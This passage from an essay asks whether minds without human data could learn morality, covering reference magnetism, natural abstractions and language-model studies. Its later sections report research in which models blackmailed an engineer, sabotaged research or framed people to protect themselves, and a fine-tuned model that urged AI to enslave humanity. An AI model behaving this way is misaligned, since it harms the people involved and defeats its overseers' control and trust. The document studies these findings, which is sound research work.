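If the pattern in our verdicts takes 2,000 bits to describe, but a nearby rule takes 300 bits and fits 900 of them, then "right" refers to what the rule describes, and people have been wrong about the other 100 cases. The visitors' verdicts may follow a different 2,000-bit pattern. If the same 300-bit rule fits 900 of their verdicts, their word refers to the same property as ours, even if they disagree with us about as many as 200 cases. But if the nearest rule takes 1,800 bits, each word refers to its own pattern,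 and the visitors are talking about something else.

So on Lewis's account, whether the visitors could even *think* about what we call right depends partly on whether morality can be reduced to a short rule. If Yudkowsky's claim about human values is also true of morality, there is no short rule to make both words refer to the same thing.

The result also depends on how much simplicity counts. With 10,000 cases and the same proportion of exceptions, the list of exceptions takes about 4,700 bits, and the exact pattern beats even the 300-bit rule. To keep the short rule ahead, someone would have to give simplicity more weight, and it is hard to see what could justify a particular weight except wanting this answer.

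Lewis's standard also seems to favour no moral property, because even "pain" would have an enormously long definition in terms of mass and charge. Van Roojen suggests that a property can be natural for a particular subject, so rightness might be natural for ethics even if it is not for physics. A realist could also hold that rightness is one of the basic properties, like mass. Words would then tend to refer to it even without a short definition in physical terms, but realists would need some other reason to think it was basic.

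Even if moral words strongly tend to refer to rightness, that would mean only that the visitors were talking about the same thing as us. People referred to water for thousands of years while believing that it was an element, and the visitors could likewise refer to rightness while being wrong about most of what is right.

### Rival words for "ought"

The philosopher Matti Eklund raises a further problem in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). He imagines a community with a word, "ought\*", that guides decisions and blame just as our "ought" does but applies to different actions. If we ask which word we ought to live by, using "ought" in its usual sense, the answer may simply be ours. The other community can say just as truly that they ought\* to live by theirs. Many realists will feel that the real question is whether one of the words is better than the other, but it is hard to ask this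 without using one of the two words or another word with rivals of its own.

Magnetism can settle what a word means when its users have left this partly open, but it does not remove the problem, because the visitors could define a word by an explicit list of ten thousand items and let that word guide their lives. A realist who wants reality to favour one way of living would have to show what was wrong with doing this.

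Eklund considers the possibility that a word's role in guiding action determines what it refers to. If so, "ought" and "ought\*" would refer to the same thing, because they have the same role, and the community Eklund imagines could not exist. This would help the visitors a great deal, because any word of theirs with this role would refer to the same thing as ours, even if morality had no short description. But someone would have to explain how guiding action could connect a word to one particular property, when bees and humans use such words to guide themselves towards opposite actions.

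### Concepts that different learners share

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that a wide range of minds would form roughly the same concepts of the world. In a litre of air, for example, collisions between molecules quickly scramble the details of how each one is moving, so someone across the room can learn little about the air except summaries such as its temperature and pressure. Any learner trying to predict the air's effects on distant things would therefore find those summaries useful. Wentworth expects the same to be true of many everyday concepts, such as "tree".

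This makes it more likely that the visitors have concepts like ours for much of the physical world, and perhaps for goals, injuries and promises too. It could also explain how a learner might get the concept of *what humans value*. Knowing that Ada loves cake helps predict what she will buy, where she will walk and what will disappoint her. A learner with enough data about people would have good reason to form a concept that summarizes what they want.

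But that concept describes humans, whom the visitors have never come across, and having it would not make anyone share the values.

The concept could also be natural in Wentworth's sense even if Yudkowsky is right about its complexity. A coastline takes a lot of information to describe, but every sailor who visits it has reason to learn its shape. Anyone who deals with humans might likewise find it useful to learn human values, even if nobody could guess those values without such contact.

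Some moral concepts might not depend on human beings. Anyone who studied several societies might need a concept of what allows creatures who depend on each other to live together in peace. Minds with a different origin could form this concept from their own history, and it might be close to part of what we mean by "good". But a concept of what allows a strong group to exploit a weak one would be just as useful to them. Both concepts would help them predict what societies do, but they couldn't learn from those predictions which kind of society to build.

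## What language models show about learning morality from human text

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, so it cannot show whether a mind could learn morality without any human data. Researchers can still use language models to help work out which human data a learner needs, by changing the writing or leaving out the moral verdicts they would normally add after this training, and seeing what the model still learns.

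### Models that have read only old books

Several groups have trained language models only on writing from before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes some much smaller models trained on about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918.

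All these models were trained from scratch. It takes less computation to give a modern model further training on old books. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *ProgressGym* for each century from the 13th to the 21st. But a model made this way has already been trained on text about the abolition of slavery and votes for women. According to *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), further training alone is unlikely to remove such knowledge.

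The models trained from scratch repeat the prejudices of their sources. Kocur warns that the Polish models produce antisemitic statements, and Levine and colleagues warn that their model, talkie, can offend people because it reflects the values of its training texts.

### Twelve moral questions for 1930

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, compared talkie's moral verdicts with those of GPT-5.5, a modern model. They took twelve questions from old opinion surveys and turned each into an unfinished sentence, such as "The death penalty for a person who has committed murder is". The other questions were about:

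- married women taking paid work, and women holding high political office
- contraception, abortion and euthanasia
- sex before marriage, sex between people of the same sex, and marriage between people of different races
- spanking children
- employing an openly homosexual teacher
- requiring a police permit to buy a gun

Each model completed each sentence with a one-word judgement and then gave a short reason. The researchers repeated this 25 times and picked one answer to represent the model, usually one from the side the model took most often. Talkie called the death penalty "justifiable", because murder is "so dreadful that it cannot be too severely punished". It called marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful", because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". It also called spanking "justifiable", though its answers were divided.

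The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve questions. This probably overstates their differences, because the researchers looked for contested questions and took four from a list that favoured topics on which American opinion had changed most. The researchers did not ask whether it is wrong to rob a neighbour or abandon a baby, on which the models would presumably agree.

GPT-5.5 is also much more capable, and its makers trained it to be careful about controversial subjects. In 94 of 300 early attempts it would not take a side, so the researchers made it choose one. A fairer comparison would use the "modern twin" that Levine and colleagues built, which has the same design and amount of training as talkie but learned from the web.

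Talkie's verdicts also don't reliably show what people thought in 1930. On the eight questions from Gallup polls, its verdicts matched the majority view in the oldest available poll on only five. All the polls were taken after 1930, and the people who wrote books and newspapers were not typical of the population.

The experiment mainly tested whether talking to such a model changes how people see the past. The 121 participants who talked to talkie lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7. The 119 who talked to GPT-5.5 lowered theirs only from 5.54 to 5.39.

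### Whether the old models reason beyond their sources

Participants who argued with talkie often pointed out that it endorsed equality in general but made judgements about particular groups that were inconsistent with that principle. Writers in 1930 had the same inconsistency, and talkie seems to have learned both the principle and the exceptions without resolving the conflict.

This is only weak evidence that a model cannot overcome a prejudice by reasoning, because Talkie is not a strong reasoner. When Levine and colleagues showed it examples of computer programs and asked for new ones, it could write only one-line programs or make small changes to the examples.

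The model's training also did not reward it for working out which moral judgements were right. A model scores better by predicting what a writer of 1930 would say next, whether or not the writer is right. Even if it could work out that there is nothing wrong with a mixed marriage, its training would still push it to predict the usual condemnation.

A real test would need a moral conclusion that someone could have reached when the training text was written but that does not appear in it. Around 1785, for example, Jeremy Bentham argued in an unpublished essay that sex between men should not be a crime, since it harmed nobody. If a capable model trained only on work printed by then made the same argument, that would be good evidence of moral reasoning. Nobody seems to have published a test like this. Finding that talkie condemns a practice common in 1930 would be much weaker evidence, because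 reformers had already condemned most such practices in print.

### Moral verdicts without labels

Researchers usually teach a model to give moral verdicts by showing it thousands of examples that people have labelled right or wrong. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tried to do without the labels. They used four models that had learned to predict text but had received no further training in how to answer questions. Their method starts with a list of unlabelled claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and works like this:

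1. Label a few of the claims true or false at random.
2. Pick a claim, and let the model choose its label in the light of the labels on the other claims.
3. If two labels contradict each other, change one or both to remove the contradiction.
4. Keep the change if it improves the score of the whole set. Occasionally keep a change that makes the score worse, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
5. Repeat until the claims have labels that fit together well.

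The score has roughly the form

Score = *a* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log P(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, the other labelled claims) − *c*,

where *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the label on claim *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *c* is the number of contradictions, and *a* sets how much weight the first part gets. Suppose there are four claims and no contradictions, and *a* is 1. If the model gives each label a probability of 90% after seeing the other three, the score is 4 × log 0.9, or about −0.4. If the labels are a jumble and each has a probability of 50%, the score is about −2.8. The method therefore looks for labels that the model could have guessed from each other.

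Alizadeh and colleagues tested the labels on 2,024 claims from the Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million everyday moral judgements. The labels agreed with people's judgements at least 81% of the time for all four models. The versions of these models that companies had trained as chatbots agreed less often, and models trained on human labels agreed no more often.

They also used ETHICS, a set of short scenarios for testing moral judgement. Here are some of the results:

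| What the model had to judge | Model | Correct when asked directly | Correct with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday right and wrong | Llama 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Everyday right and wrong | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Justice and duties | Llama 8B | about 58% | about 80% |
| Justice and duties | Llama 70B | under 80% | 94% |
| Which experience is more pleasant | Llama 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Which experience is more pleasant | Llama 70B | 76% | 82% |

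On these scenarios, models trained on human labels did better than models using the new method alone. The latter caught up on most tasks when Alizadeh and colleagues trained them on labels the models themselves had produced.

The last two rows come from a test that its designers associate with utilitarianism. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the models do badly because weighing consequences is hard. But in their example, the model only has to decide whether playing hide-and-seek is more pleasant when a little brother giggles or when it tires him out for a nap. The models may struggle because the two experiences are so similar that the answer is a matter of taste.

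### Why this still depends on human judgement

The method removes the labels, but not the moral judgements in the text the models first learned from. That text is full of novels, court judgments, advice columns and arguments about who behaved badly. A model's success without labels therefore doesn't show that it learned moral values without human moral judgements.

If every label were reversed, so that kindness counted as wrong and cruelty as right, the labels would be just as consistent and follow just as regular a pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about people who want the opposite of what they seem to want raises the same problem. The method presumably avoids the reversed labels because the model has already learned from human text which acts people call wrong.

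The benchmark answers are also human verdicts, so a high score measures agreement with people rather than moral truth. Some of the score may reflect memorization, since ETHICS had been public for years and parts of it could have been in the models' training data.

Making verdicts fit together can correct some prejudices, though. Alizadeh and colleagues combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people to produce 8,094 claims, such as "women have the right to equal pay". The original models got about 12% of these wrong and the chatbots about 10%, compared with 4.1% for the new method. When a model's answers give most groups a right, it can predict that the remaining groups have it too.

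The same pressure could spread a prejudice if most of the verdicts reflected it. In a model trained on writers who denied a right to nearly everyone, the few verdicts that granted it would look out of place.

This is encouraging for visitors with access to our libraries, who might be able to work out what people would say about a new case without asking anyone to label examples. It doesn't help visitors who have no human writing.

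### One part of the model for many kinds of verdict

If a model's morality came from a short rule, researchers might find a small part of the model that applies it. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked for such a part in 14 models. They tested attention heads, which carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a few words, such as one about comforting a crying child and one about mocking the child. They copied one head's activity from the first phrase into the second and measured how much the model's verdict changed.

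In each language model they tested, researchers picked out ten attention heads that affected moral verdicts. These heads mattered about as much for verdicts about whether something was imprudent, rude, ugly or badly reasoned. Their share of the total effect on moral verdicts was 1.00 times their share on the other kinds when the prompt contained the word "morally", and 0.90 times without it. Removing the heads reduced the model's preference for the better of two phrases by a fifth to a quarter. On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, it reduced the difference between the model's verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, whereas removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

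These models use some compact machinery for evaluation that isn't specific to morality, but they can still distinguish between standards of evaluation. When Liga and colleagues asked which standard a phrase involved, the models chose the same one as human annotators 81% to 92% of the time.

The part of a language model that carries a moral verdict can be small even if the rule for reaching that verdict is not. Every film in a cinema appears on the same screen, but knowing how the screen works would not help anyone predict the plots. The information about which acts are cruel could be spread across the rest of the model and take up a great deal of space.

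*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study that used a simple formula to identify moral categories such as fairness from models' internal activity. But it also cites evidence of "moral hypocrisy", in which a model's verdicts on particular cases do not match the principles it endorses. A model that derived all its verdicts from a few principles should not show this mismatch.

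### Bad behaviour that spreads

Stronger evidence for some kind of compact core comes from an unintended effect of training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The examples had nothing to do with morality outside programming. But when the researchers asked the trained model about other subjects, it sometimes gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave humanity. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were bad in this way, compared with none of the original model's.

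When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the wider bad behaviour did not appear, even though the code was the same. Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) later produced similar bad behaviour by training models on bad medical advice. At OpenAI, Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of internal activity linked to disreputable characters in the training text, and could increase or reduce the behaviour by adjusting that pattern.

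If a model stored its morality as a list of unconnected entries, changing the entry for computer code should not have changed the others, so something must connect them. But the connection may be a switch between characters the model learned from its training text. Choosing between a hero and a villain takes only one bit of information, while the description of what heroes and villains do comes from the stories in that text.

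Once a model has learned from human writing, a very short instruction may be enough to pick out good behaviour. This is compatible with the claim that morality has no simple core, because the same instruction would be useless to a mind that had not learned from that writing. The instruction's length reflects conditional complexity, which is how much must be specified given what the model already knows, whereas ordinary complexity is how much must be specified from scratch.

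### Teaching reasons as well as verdicts

Good behaviour seems harder to spread. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce misbehaviour in older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In fictional tests, the model could protect itself or advance its goals by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it did so in 22% of cases.

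The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced very similar temptations and resisted them. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then changed the examples so that the assistant also discussed the ethics of what it was doing, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this material, the rate fell to about 1%.

A much smaller set of examples worked just as well. It had 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the largest set of temptations. In each example, a user had an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, so the model never had to resist a temptation itself. The model trained on this set also did better on a broader test of its behaviour. Claude had rewritten the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out that step, the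 rate was 19%.

One explanation is that a reason contains more information than a verdict. An assistant that declines to blackmail an engineer might be following the rule "don't blackmail people", "don't threaten engineers" or "don't send emails about private matters". If it explains that blackmail forces people to act against their will, most of the other rules don't fit that explanation. Learning from reasons can therefore work better even if morality is complicated, as long as the same reasons apply in many situations.

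Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, give direct evidence that examples alone leave much about a model's values undetermined. They trained models on different documents about the principles a model should follow, then gave them identical examples of good behaviour. The models learned different values depending on which documents they were trained on.

None of this shows that a model found a short moral rule. People wrote the constitution, and the model that learned from the reasons had already been trained on an enormous amount of human moral argument. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the model misbehaved more when the AI in the story was not called Claude. If the model had learned a general principle, the name should not have affected its behaviour.

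Kutasov and colleagues report in *Teaching Claude Why* that training on examples of resisting temptation, similar to the cases in the test, lowered the rate of misbehaviour on that test but did not reduce it on separate automated audits. The paper shows that moral training can carry over to new situations, but not that it usually does. If the models have a compact moral core, training on examples of good behaviour alone does not reliably reach it.

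### The experiment nobody has done

All these models learned from text that contains human moral judgements. The obvious next step is to train a capable model on text or experience with no moral content and see whether it reaches any moral conclusions. One suggested test would check whether AI systems trained without any explicit moral data reach recognizably ethical conclusions about terms such as "wellbeing" as they get better at reasoning.

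The first obstacle to removing moral judgements from training text is that factual writing is full of moral words. Historians write that a king *murdered* his brother, doctors report *neglect*, and journalists describe *corrupt* officials. Deleting only those words would leave gaps that a good model could learn to fill, while deleting every passage that contains them would remove much of history, law, medicine and fiction. Even without moral words, a statement that a court sent a man to prison for taking a horse shows what people condemn.

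Nearly perfect filtering might not be enough either. Suppose 1% of talkie's 260 billion tokens expressed moral judgements and a filter caught 99.9% of them. About 2.6 million tokens would get through, close to the number in the ethical advice that changed Claude's behaviour so much. Claude already knew a great deal about morality when it was trained on that advice, so the remaining tokens would probably have less effect, but it wouldn't be safe to assume they had none.

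Removing everything written after a certain date is much easier, but even that has proved difficult for researchers. Talkie can give a little information about the Second World War. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, tried to build a Chinese model from books written before 1840. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty mentioned in its opening lines, but this treated the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, as a reference to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. After a careful repair, Liu still found at least four books that seem to be later than 1840, and an old medical text with 2,741 editor's notes from 1924.

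None of Liu's tests on the finished model revealed this leftover material. Someone who had tried to remove moral content might likewise be unable to tell from the model's answers whether they had succeeded. People also disagree about which sentences count as moral content, whereas every book has a date, even if nobody has recorded it.

It would also be hard to question the model. A model that had never seen the word "wrong" could not answer questions about what is wrong, and teaching it the word with examples would give it human moral judgements. Training a model to hold a conversation can also reintroduce what the filter removed. Levine and colleagues used modern Claude models to improve talkie's conversation, and they acknowledge that this made its behaviour less true to its period. Luo and colleagues more strictly limited their model's training answers to words from the old source passage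 and a few common function words. A similar limit could keep moral words out of the answers, but the answers could still convey moral ideas.

Researchers could instead watch what the model does, but a model that only predicts text has no aims of its own. If researchers gave it aims, they would be choosing them, as the designers of the cooperation experiments chose their agents' rewards.

The model would also have to be capable enough that a failure could not be explained by general weakness. Filtering leaves less to learn from, and a weak model might miss a moral truth for the same reason that it misses a truth of geometry. One solution would be to train several models of the same size, removing different amounts of moral text from some and the same amounts of randomly chosen text from others. If agreement with human verdicts fell only when moral text was removed, and fell to chance when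 none was left, the models must have been getting their verdicts from that text. If some agreement remained after every improvement to the filter, it would become harder to attribute to moral text that the filter had missed.

Even then, the model would have learned from facts about people, for example that parents feed their children and that injured people call for help. It would be like visitors who may watch human beings but never hear their moral judgements. To imitate visitors who have never met us, researchers would also have to remove the facts about people, leaving only text about mathematics, physics and perhaps other animals, or train the model on experience in a simulated world. Such a model would have no human language in which to express what it had learned.
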